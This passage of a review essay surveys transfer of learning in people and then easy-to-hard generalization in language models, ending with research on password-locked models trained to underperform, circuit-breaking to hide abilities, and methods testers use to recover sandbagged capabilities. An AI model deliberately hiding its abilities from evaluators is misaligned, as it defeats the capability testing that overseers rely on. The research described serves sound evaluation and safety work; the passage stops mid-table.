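Newer reviews mostly find the same pattern, though several reviewers are less sure than Gobet and Sala that far transfer is zero. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials. Averaged across memory exercises, video games, mindfulness and physical activity, training improved working memory itself by 0.335 standard deviations, with no clear difference between the four types. Syed and colleagues think the effect may be too small to matter much in daily life. *Can we enhance working memory?*, a 2024 review of bias in the field, discusses evidence that some estimates of this kind are too high because researchers tested people on variants of the exercise they had practised.

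*There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) found no consistent evidence that general training of perception or thinking improves athletes' performance on the field. In one review, only one study measured a sporting outcome, and it had nine trained footballers and seven controls. Coaches thought the trained players' passing had become more accurate, but not their dribbling or shooting. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (2026) covers nine studies of games designed for training. The games consistently improved the abilities people practised. Some studies also found gains in mathematics or classroom behaviour, but others found none outside the games.

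*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) pooled trials in people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking short of dementia. Across eight trials with 586 participants, the far-transfer effect was 0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.81. One trial reported an effect of 1.97, while the others were mostly near zero or differed in direction. The interval includes both no benefit and a large one, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier null result.

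The most surprising recent result comes from ACTIVE, a large trial that randomly assigned older adults to one of three kinds of mental training or to no training. In 2022 Gobet and Sala listed it among the programmes that had produced no compelling evidence of far transfer. Coe and colleagues (2026) then reported a twenty-year follow-up of participants who were 65 or over when they spent five to six weeks learning to find visual information quickly on a screen. Those who also had further sessions one to three years later were less likely to be diagnosed with dementia, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026). UF Health's *Decades later brain training lowers dementia risk* puts the reduction at one quarter.

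If this holds up, several weeks of simple practice, with follow-up sessions in later years, affected something far removed from the practised task. But the control group was passive, and only one of the three kinds of training showed the benefit. People who finished the training and returned for more may also have been healthier to begin with than the untrained group as a whole. Participants' expectations seem unlikely to explain diagnoses made up to twenty years later, so the result deserves more weight than a short-lived gain on a reasoning test. But it would show that practice can delay a decline, which is different from giving someone a new skill.

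### Detterman's case against transfer

The American psychologist Douglas Detterman had reached a similar conclusion in 1993, without a meta-analysis. He called his opening chapter of the essay collection *Transfer on Trial* the case for the prosecution, and argued in it that most studies fail to find transfer and that those that claim to find it do so only by using very generous criteria. In the tumour-puzzle experiments, for example, many people needed a hint that an earlier story was relevant. Detterman thought Thorndike's conclusion still held after a century of research, that transfer is rare and its likelihood depends on how similar the two situations are. His practical advice was that "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted in Econlib, 2011).

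*How People Learn*, from the National Academies Press, describes a student who learned, with a huge amount of practice, to repeat very long strings of digits. He did this partly by reading them as running times, so that 3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile. When the researchers tested him on letters, he was back to repeating about seven, because he had learned a method for numbers rather than enlarged his memory.

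Some of the failures that Detterman counted may have happened because the learners had little to transfer. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), point out that in several well-known cases the learners had never properly mastered the first task. They also object to Detterman's definition of transfer, "the degree to which a behavior will be repeated in a new situation", because it misses cases where people use what they learned without repeating a behaviour. In an example from *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005), someone who understands why a dressmaker's scissors have a flat lower blade may pick a different pair for a different job. The definition also misses shoppers who compare prices by a method of their own instead of the one they learned at school.

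These replies show that a strict definition of transfer misses some cases, but they do little to support formal discipline. The working-memory trials measured only whether scores on other tests went up, and did not require anyone to repeat a behaviour.

### Nine kinds of distance

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, think the argument over far transfer has lasted so long because the two sides are comparing different things. "Far" can mean a new subject, a new place or a gap of ten years, and an experiment may be far in one respect and near in the rest. They propose nine dimensions, three for what people transfer and six for how the setting changes. The right-hand column of the table below applies these dimensions to Gick and Holyoak's experiment, in which students memorised the fortress story and then tried to solve the tumour puzzle.

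| Dimension | What can vary | Fortress story, then tumour puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure, a way of representing a problem, or a general principle | General principle: divide a force and let it converge |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | Carrying out the skill, recognising that it applies, recalling it unaided | All three without a hint; a hint reduces the need to recognise |
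| Knowledge domain | Similar or different subjects | Far: warfare and medicine |
| Physical context | Same room or a different place | Near |
| Temporal context | Minutes or years later | Near: the same session |
| Functional context | Same or different purpose, such as school and work | Near: both parts of an experiment |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Near: alone both times |
| Modality | Same or different form, such as writing and handiwork | Near: both in words |

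The experiment tests transfer that is far on one of the six dimensions of setting and near on the other five, yet most students failed without a hint. A doctor who had to remember the fortress story at work years later would presumably do worse, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much worse.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single effect size for far transfer is "misguided". They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers have not tested the conditions that matter for many important questions. In 2019, 48 researchers similarly criticised the meta-analyses of cognitive training, arguing that programmes differ and each should be expected to have its own effects.

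Gobet and Sala answer the second complaint well. Whether programmes differ in their effects is an empirical question, and after allowing for chance they found no sign of a difference. But this only partly answers Barnett and Ceci, because the experiments in the meta-analyses are much alike on the nine dimensions. People practise a game or exercise for some weeks, then soon afterwards take standard tests of reasoning or school subjects. Consistent results are good evidence about experiments of this sort, but they can't establish an invariant of human cognition, since most combinations of the nine dimensions are missing from the data.

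### Learning the next thing

Bransford and Schwartz argue that the best measure of transfer is how well people learn the next thing, or their "preparation for future learning". An employer, for example, hopes that a new recruit's education will make the job quicker to learn, but does not expect the recruit to know all of it on the first day. In most transfer experiments, though, people have to solve a new problem with no books, no colleagues and no second attempt. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after juries kept away from outside information.

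The two measures can give opposite impressions. When Kay Burgess asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan the recovery of a state's bald eagles, both groups produced very poor plans. She then asked what they would want to find out. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports them and what had endangered them. The college students' questions were better, but Burgess did not measure whether those students learned faster, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge.

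A later experiment by Schwartz and Martin did measure learning, in fifteen classes of ninth-grade students. The students had to compare scores from different distributions, such as a record in the high jump and a record in the javelin. The solution is to divide each score's distance from its own average by the usual spread. Some students spent about half an hour trying to invent a method, and none found a general one. Others learned a correct method from a teacher and practised it. A later test included a worked example of a similar calculation for half of each group and, near the end, a new problem of the same kind for everyone.

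The students who had tried and failed to invent a method and then saw the example solved the final problem about twice as often as any of the other three groups. Those who had tried to invent a method but didn't see the example did no better than the students who had learned from the teacher. The students who had learned from the teacher did equally well whether or not they saw the example. An ordinary transfer test, with no worked example, would have shown no difference between the two ways of teaching.

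Schwartz and Bransford had found something similar with college students learning theories of memory. One group looked for patterns in data from classic experiments, and another summarised a chapter that explained the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data made more than twice as many correct predictions about the results of a new experiment as those who had summarised the chapter. A third group, which studied the data twice and heard no lecture, did badly.

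Studies of practical skills have often let people keep learning the new task. Bransford and Schwartz note that in Singley and Anderson's work on text editors, the benefit of knowing one editor was much clearer on the second day with a new editor than on the first. Schwartz and colleagues add that earlier experience often slows people down at first and helps only after some practice.

This is a gap in the evidence that Detterman relied on and in the meta-analyses, but the successes come from lessons close to what people learned next. Trying to compare sports records prepared students for a worked example about comparing scores, but there is no evidence that it would have prepared them for chemistry. Similarly, a language model might score no higher on hard questions after easy training and yet need less specialist material to master them later. A single test straight after the easy training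 would miss that benefit.

### Easy lessons and hard problems in one subject

The meta-analyses most directly test whether exercising a general mental ability improves performance in unrelated subjects. In people, any improvement is usually too small for even hundreds of experiments to detect reliably. A person who practises memory games or chess should not expect to become noticeably better at laboratory science.

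School science lessons are different because they share content with expert work in the same field. *How People Learn* calls it "vertical transfer" when a simple skill is part of a more complex one, as writing letters is part of writing words. Sala and colleagues think it reasonable to expect analytic geometry to help with calculus, and Gobet and Sala give algebra and geometry as an example of near transfer. The size of such benefits cannot be estimated from their data, because all the near transfer they measured was from memory exercises to memory tests.

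The n-back task is the closest thing to an easy-to-hard test in this literature. A person watches a series of letters and says whether each matches the one shown n places earlier, so a 3-back task is harder than a 2-back task. Gobet and Sala say everyone agrees that progress from 2-back to 3-back is near transfer. Syed and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 randomised trials in which n-back training had a medium-sized effect on new n-back tasks and a minimal effect on reasoning. But the step from 2-back to 3-back requires no new knowledge, so it differs from the step from school chemistry to expert chemistry, which requires a great deal.

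On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, a person who goes from school science to expert laboratory work stays in roughly the same knowledge domain, but nearly everything else changes, including the place, the purpose, the people involved, and the format, which shifts from written answers to work by hand. Some of these distances matter less for a language model that answers written questions in both cases, because its physical setting does not change and it does not forget as time passes.

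Another difference is that a pretrained model may already have latent ability in the specialist subject, in which case training on easy examples would only need to bring it out. The chess lessons could not do this for the children in the experiments, because they had never acquired a command of mathematics.

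## Language models trained on easy material and tested on hard

In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training a pretrained model on easy questions often brought out its latent ability on hard ones almost as well as training it on hard questions did. Other researchers have since found much weaker effects, partly because they measured difficulty and improvement differently.

### School questions and college tests

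Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers.

| Question set | What it contains | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science, multiple choice | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, five subjects | Mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, multiple choice | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts |
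| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The table shows one way of dividing each set. The seven measures of difficulty also included the kind of thinking a question requires, the length of its answer, and how hard it is for weaker language models to learn to answer it.

The researchers either put up to ten solved examples in the model's prompt or trained on 160. Training either adjusted a small number of added weights or produced a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and leaves the model unchanged. Putting examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for every human measure of difficulty. Adjusting weights gave similar results on three of the sets but recovered less of the gap on the arithmetic problems.

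In one result from Hase and colleagues' slides, training on easy examples produced 97% of the gain from training on hard ones, but both gains were modest. The model answered 83.1% of the hard questions correctly with no training, 89.7% after training on easy examples and 89.9% after training on hard ones. Easy examples therefore added 6.6 percentage points and hard examples 6.8. Neither added much because the model could already answer most of the questions. If specialists could answer all of them, the model would still be about ten points behind after either kind of training.

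Easy questions are also cheaper to write, and people make fewer mistakes answering them. Doctoral students and people with doctorates can get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one, training on easy questions more often than not gave better results for the same budget. On the MMLU set, training on easy questions also gave better results when 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong. This matters for misuse because someone without expert knowledge can check the answers to school exercises but not to specialist problems.

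Hase and colleagues think that easy examples encourage a model to give true answers, including to hard questions if it has the knowledge. To check whether the examples only show the model what an answer should look like, they wrote trivially simple questions in the same format as two of the tests. Scores on the hard questions depended on how difficult the examples were, so the format alone could not explain the improvement. The researchers do not claim that the models learned new skills. They also could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the pretraining text, so some correct answers may have come from memory.

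The further the training questions were below the test in difficulty, the less they helped. Training on eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on the college test, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. Training on high-school questions recovered close to 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so model size made little difference.

### Weak supervisors and good judges

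A few weeks before Hase and colleagues published their results, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when some of the training labels are wrong, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for those people. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

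The larger model nearly always did better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues took the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the larger model would have reached with correct labels, and measured how much of it the larger model closed. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. It closed nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, large models usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

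These percentages are measured from the weak supervisor's score, while the ones that Hase and colleagues report are measured from the untrained large model's score. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 20, and a large model scores 50 untrained, 40 after training on the supervisor's labels, and 60 after training on correct labels. By the OpenAI measure, the large model has closed 20 of the 40 points between the supervisor's score and 60, or 50%. By the measure that Hase and colleagues use, the figure is −100%, because training took away ten points when correct labels would have added ten. On chess puzzles, some large models did in fact do worse after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they had with no training.

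Burns and colleagues also used chess puzzles to test easy-to-hard generalization directly, this time training on correct solutions. Each puzzle on their source website has an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve it. The researchers fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on the test puzzles as a whole, and often on those rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. The models had so many training examples that a lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason.

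Results were more encouraging on language tasks, where large models generalized well after training on only the easiest 30% of questions, as ranked by GPT-4. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the limits of learning from a weak supervisor mainly to the supervisor's errors and the training objective. It also warns that a strong model trained for too long starts to copy those errors.

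People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to use the same gap between recognising and producing solutions in language models. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a five-level set of competition problems, as easy. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on solutions to the easy levels, and 35.4% after training on solutions to all five. The test included easy problems, so the difference on the hard ones alone could be larger.

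Sun and colleagues then trained reward models, which score solutions instead of writing them, on the easy levels only. When a reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%. Much of this improvement came from making many attempts, since taking the most common of 256 answers already gave 43% to 46%. They also used a reward model in reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, which was better than supervised fine-tuning on solutions from all five levels.

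In this work, human supervision covered only the easy questions, but the models also practised on the hard ones without being given the answers. A reward model, like any other reward, can only reinforce solutions that the model being trained sometimes produces.

### When people and models find different questions hard

Because a question that is easy for a ten-year-old can be hard for a language model, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how models perform. They used item response theory, a method that test designers developed for exams such as university entrance tests, with language models as the test-takers. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the record of who answered what correctly.

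In the version they used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and about 12% when it is two units below. A computer searches for the values of θ and β that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

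Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions from models' answers on a public leaderboard. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had attempted each of six question sets: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, a harder version of MMLU, and two sets of reasoning problems. They checked the estimates on newer models whose answers had not been used to make them, and these models also scored lower on the questions estimated to be harder.

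The estimates agreed only weakly with human measures. Kordi and colleagues compared them using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable across datasets, since the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in the harder version of MMLU. School grade was no better, because the questions for each grade were spread fairly evenly from the easiest for models to the hardest.

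A training set of third-grade questions probably includes many that are hard for language models, and a college test includes many that are easy for them. The jump in difficulty in the earlier results may therefore be smaller for a model than it would be for a pupil.

Kordi and colleagues tested wider jumps by sorting each question set by estimated difficulty and dividing it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Scores improved most in the bins next to the training bin. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was wide, some models scored lower than before training.

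A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest questions in the harder version of MMLU improved on other easy questions, but the benefit shrank quickly on questions of medium difficulty and above. On one of the reasoning sets, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Results varied a good deal between question sets. On ARC, almost none of the training made a difference. On GSM8K, Qwen models carried over some of what they learned, while Llama models mostly did not.

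Some of these bins are small, with 117 questions in a tenth of ARC and about 75 in a tenth of the smallest set, so any single comparison could be luck. The hardest bins probably contain most of the questions with a wrong official answer, because nearly every model will "fail" those. Training on such questions would hurt performance for reasons unrelated to difficulty. But the overall pattern appeared in models of different sizes and families, and wrong official answers would not explain why training on the easiest questions helps so little on the hard ones.

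### Moving away from the practised problem

Tests can differ from training material in more than difficulty. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied what the two had in common, one feature at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 programming contest problems, then tested it on the same problems, the same problems in another programming language, and versions with a new story but the same task. They also tested it on different problems that needed the same kind of algorithm, and on recent problems that they had not matched to the training problems in any way.

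Longer training usually improves a model's score on both the practised problems and new ones, which makes methods hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and compared copies that did equally well on the practised problems. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt when the two trained models solved about 60% of the practised ones. The last column is for the untrained model, whose prompt included the solution to the practised problem that the test problem was based on or matched with.

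| Test problem | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The practised problem | 26% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| Same problem, other programming language | 24% | 41% | 54% | 57% |
| Same task, new story | 29% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| Different problem, same kind of algorithm | 24% | 19% | 33% | 17% |
| Unmatched problem | 22% | 22% | 35% | 10% |

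Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy written solutions, and most of the benefit disappeared when the problem's story changed. The model seems to have learned which algorithm went with which wording. It also picked up habits from the programming language of the training solutions. When it had to write in the other language, an average of 17.6% of its programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions the model had written itself caused less of this damage and preserved more of the improvement on the distant problems.

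The advantage of reinforcement learning on the last two rows is less certain than it looks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, and again with a different 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning still did better on problems close to the practised ones, but the methods did about equally well on distant ones. The distant problems were also harder by the contests' ratings, averaging 2,076 compared with 1,706 for the practised ones, so some of the decline may be due to difficulty.

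The row with the new story closely resembles Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the fortress and the tumour, in which people often failed to notice that an earlier story was relevant. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model a hint. It solved 64.4% of the problems with a new story when its prompt contained only the code of a solved example, 71.7% when it was also told how the example was related to the new problem, and 80.1% when it was given an outline of the algorithm as well. Neither addition helped much when the example came from a different problem.

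### Disagreement about easy data

Researchers who trained models with reinforcement learning have reached different conclusions about training on easy problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained five copies of a model, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The copies trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. All five copies had nearly identical average scores across the five levels, so the averages did not show this difference.

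Chen and colleagues included each copy's own training problems in that comparison, which gave every copy an advantage at its own level. In a second experiment, they used equal numbers of new problems from each level and chose the version of each copy with the highest overall score. Training on the two hardest levels then gave the best results. Pikus and colleagues, whose study Kordi and colleagues discuss, also found that the hardest examples produced the largest gains and easy examples produced only small ones.

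*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the complex problems, and reinforcement learning worked best. The models found it harder to carry a procedure over to a different way of presenting the problem than to a more complex problem of the same form.

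Supervised fine-tuning also had mixed effects in *MetaLint* (2025), a study of code linting, which checks programs for poor style and other bad practices. After fine-tuning on violations that are easy to detect, one model became worse at finding the hard ones and another improved slightly. Further training to prefer better answers over worse ones did help with the hard violations. The researchers still considered supervised fine-tuning necessary because it taught the model the required format.

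The strongest case for training on easy problems comes from on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own attempt at a problem, and a stronger teacher model rates each small piece of text in it. Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, problems it solved in none, and a random mixture. Students trained on 25,000 problems of any one kind scored almost the same on harder competition mathematics. Even grade-school problems from GSM8K gave more than 80% of the random mixture's improvement.

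In this method, the student learns very little from the problems themselves. It learns mostly from the teacher, which already has the ability and gives detailed feedback at every step, whether the problem is easy or hard. That may also be why Li and colleagues found that students trained only on mathematics came close to the teacher's level in programming when both models descended from the same original model. But when the teacher was worse at science than the student, training on mathematics lowered the student's science score. These experiments mainly show how easily one model's ability passes to another, so they do not show what a model could gain from a textbook and an answer key.

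### When something else is easier to learn than the truth

If Hase and colleagues are right, easy examples work because a model has some internal representation of truth that applies to both easy and hard questions. But other features of a statement can be just as prominent inside the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard training under those conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder material. They compared it with several methods that use no correct answers.

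In one test, each method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem. The prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This irrelevant remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mattered less, and a change of tense made almost no difference. In another test, the methods had to say whether political statements were true. Nearly all of them gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

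Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on picking out malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured the chance that a method rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The probe trained only on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters and 0.67 with one of 8 billion. The larger model's result is surprisingly good, and it was better than any other method achieved when nearly all the training commands were safe. It shows that very simple supervision can sometimes carry over to a very different task.

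No method did well throughout. In their March 2026 summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the methods were often as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. A person who relied on such a method for questions beyond their own knowledge could not tell its good answers from its bad ones. These results cast doubt on the idea that a general sense of truth explains easy-to-hard generalization. However, the researchers did not test supervised fine-tuning, and the models had to judge each statement without first reasoning in writing.

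### Why the results differ

Many of these findings are compatible once one looks at what each group of researchers compared.

| Study | Who or what defined difficulty | What the scores were compared with | Widest gap | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | The untrained model and training on hard questions | Third grade to college | Examples in the prompt, linear probes, light fine-tuning |
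| Burns and colleagues, chess puzzles | People's success at the puzzles | The untrained model | Below 800 to above 2,000 Elo | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues | Levels in MATH | Training on all levels | Levels 1–3 to levels 4–5 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning |
| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | The untrained model | Easiest tenth to hardest tenth | Supervised fine-tuning |
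| Chen and colleagues | Levels in MATH | Training on other levels | Level 1 to level 5 | Reinforcement learning |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly the teacher's success | Training on a random mixture | Grade-school to competition mathematics | Distillation from a stronger model |

Hase and colleagues asked whether training on easy questions works as well as training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether it works better than no training. Both answers can be correct, because easy training can recover most of the gap between no training and hard training even when that gap is very small. Kordi and colleagues did not test their models on new questions from the difficulty bin they had trained on, so they have no score for hard training, which is needed to calculate how much of the gap easy training recovered.

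The studies also started with different kinds of models. In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained, and such a model often needs some help to answer questions properly. Kordi and colleagues used models whose developers had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions. That earlier training may have already brought out much of the ability that easy examples can bring out. Open-weight models are often released in both versions, so an estimate of how much training on easy examples helps depends on which version the tester starts with.

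The training method may partly explain why scores fell below those of the untrained model. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 68.8% of the MATH test before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the standard solutions lowered this to 23.6%. Fine-tuning on detailed reasoning written by another model lowered it only to 42.0%, and reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 74.0%. The training problems came from the same source as the test, so a gap in difficulty cannot explain the loss. Fine-tuning probably replaced the model's way of solving problems with a worse one from the solutions. The same may have happened in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues, though it would not explain why their results became worse as the gap in difficulty grew.

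Training on easy material seems to help less as the gap in difficulty between training and test widens, however difficulty is defined. Gains shrank between third grade and college, between easy and expert chess puzzles, and between the lowest and highest difficulty bins. Li and colleagues found no such decline, but their student models had a stronger model to learn from. The evidence suggests that training on only easy exercises and their answers will help with somewhat harder questions of the same kind but can't be relied on for the hardest ones. Reinforcement learning may extend the range a little. This evidence doesn't rule out a large improvement in a model that has strong latent ability but shows it poorly.

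### Exam questions and expert work

Even the hardest items in these tests are mostly exam questions, including college multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics, chess puzzles and programming contest problems. Most specialists couldn't solve some of them, but each is short, states everything the solver needs to know, and has an answer that someone can check. An expert's work may take days, and the expert also has to decide what the problem is and notice when something has gone wrong. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as open scientific problems.

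The models are also small or old by current standards. Kordi and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used one with 4 billion in their main experiment. Some of the questions are no longer hard even for models of this size. The 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used could answer 88.4% of the GSM8K problems before they trained it. Larger models may have more latent ability that training on easy examples could bring out, but they may also show more of it without that training.

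A long task is also harder than its individual steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. Raising the success rate per step to 98% would bring this to about 67%. A small improvement on short questions could therefore greatly improve success on long tasks, provided it carried over to every step.

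Li and colleagues tested student models on chains of competition problems, in which the answer to one problem became an input to the next. Students trained only on single problems improved on the chains as well, and came close to the teacher's level when student and teacher had the same origin. The larger of the two students gained almost nothing on the chains from a teacher of different origin, although that teacher was better at mathematics.

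## Recovering abilities a model already has from few examples

When a model does much better after a little training, its scores do not show whether the training taught it something new or brought out an ability it already had. Researchers can tell which if they know beforehand what the model can do. Some have therefore trained models to hide an ability, then measured how much further training it takes to recover it.

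### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. The training examples showed good answers when the password was in the prompt and a much weaker model's answers when it wasn't. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code about as badly as one with 1 billion unless it was given the password.

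The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. They used the score with the password as the upper reference point, because it measured what the model could already do. If fine-tuning raised the score without the password to that level, the model had almost certainly recovered an existing ability.

They tried this with programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the first three tasks, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on 4. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution contains many words that show the model how to answer, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which the model can memorise without learning anything general.

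The lock can also be something other than a password, such as the language of the problem. In one variation, a model solved mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to make it solve Spanish problems correctly too.

Demonstrations from one part of a test often restored performance on the rest. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics, or one range of difficulty, worked as well as fine-tuning on a mixture of all of them. When a model's programming and mathematics abilities were both locked behind passwords, training on one also helped with the other, even if the passwords were different. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject.

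This is much better than most easy-to-hard scores for ordinary models, but the locked models had less to learn. They only had to stop imitating a weaker model, which improved their answers in every subject and at every level of difficulty.

### Where recovery fell short

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, they did better than that weaker model but often stayed far below their level with the password, however many answers they trained on. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities because a tester may have no expert answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which could have underestimated Claude 3's abilities.

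They also left one subject out of the locking and later fine-tuned on that subject alone. This was not a very effective way to recover the locked abilities. The models had started to underperform in the omitted subject too, and recovery took about as many examples as usual.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the problems, and so produced few correct solutions to reward. Training it first on a few mediocre demonstrations helped.

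These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of the models to do the task well, so the hidden ability was probably easier to bring out than one merely picked up in pretraining. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers raised scores slightly. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that a model might be harder to unlock if it underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning.

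In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind a hidden ability, to make that ability harder to recover. Well-chosen prompts could still recover it on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, prompts mostly failed but fine-tuning worked. The researchers recommended that testers fine-tune whenever they can.

Later results complicate that advice. Hofstätter and colleagues had found that altering a model's internal activity while it answers was ineffective, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a version that did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. On three models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026)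 reports cases where fine-tuning did badly. Two password-locked models averaged 39% and 21% after light fine-tuning, with large differences between repeated runs, but scored 58% and 51% when the prompt included five solved examples. One circuit-broken model did better with fine-tuning, scoring 55%, compared with 27% with the five examples. A tester who tries only one method can therefore miss an ability that another would have brought out easily.

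### Training on one mathematics problem

Nobody hides an ability in an ordinary model on purpose, so researchers have to infer from the results of training whether the model already had it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single mathematics problem and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

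The problem did not have to be hard or especially well chosen. Nearly as good was a problem about how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do every step, though it sometimes got the final cube root wrong. In 57.8% of 128 attempts it answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8. Most of the other problems Wang and colleagues tried also added around 30 points or more. The main exceptions were one with a wrong official answer and one that was too difficult, because the model hardly ever earned a reward on either.

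The next table shows how much of the improvement the wind problem could produce in other ways.

| What the researchers did with the wind problem | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 36.0% |
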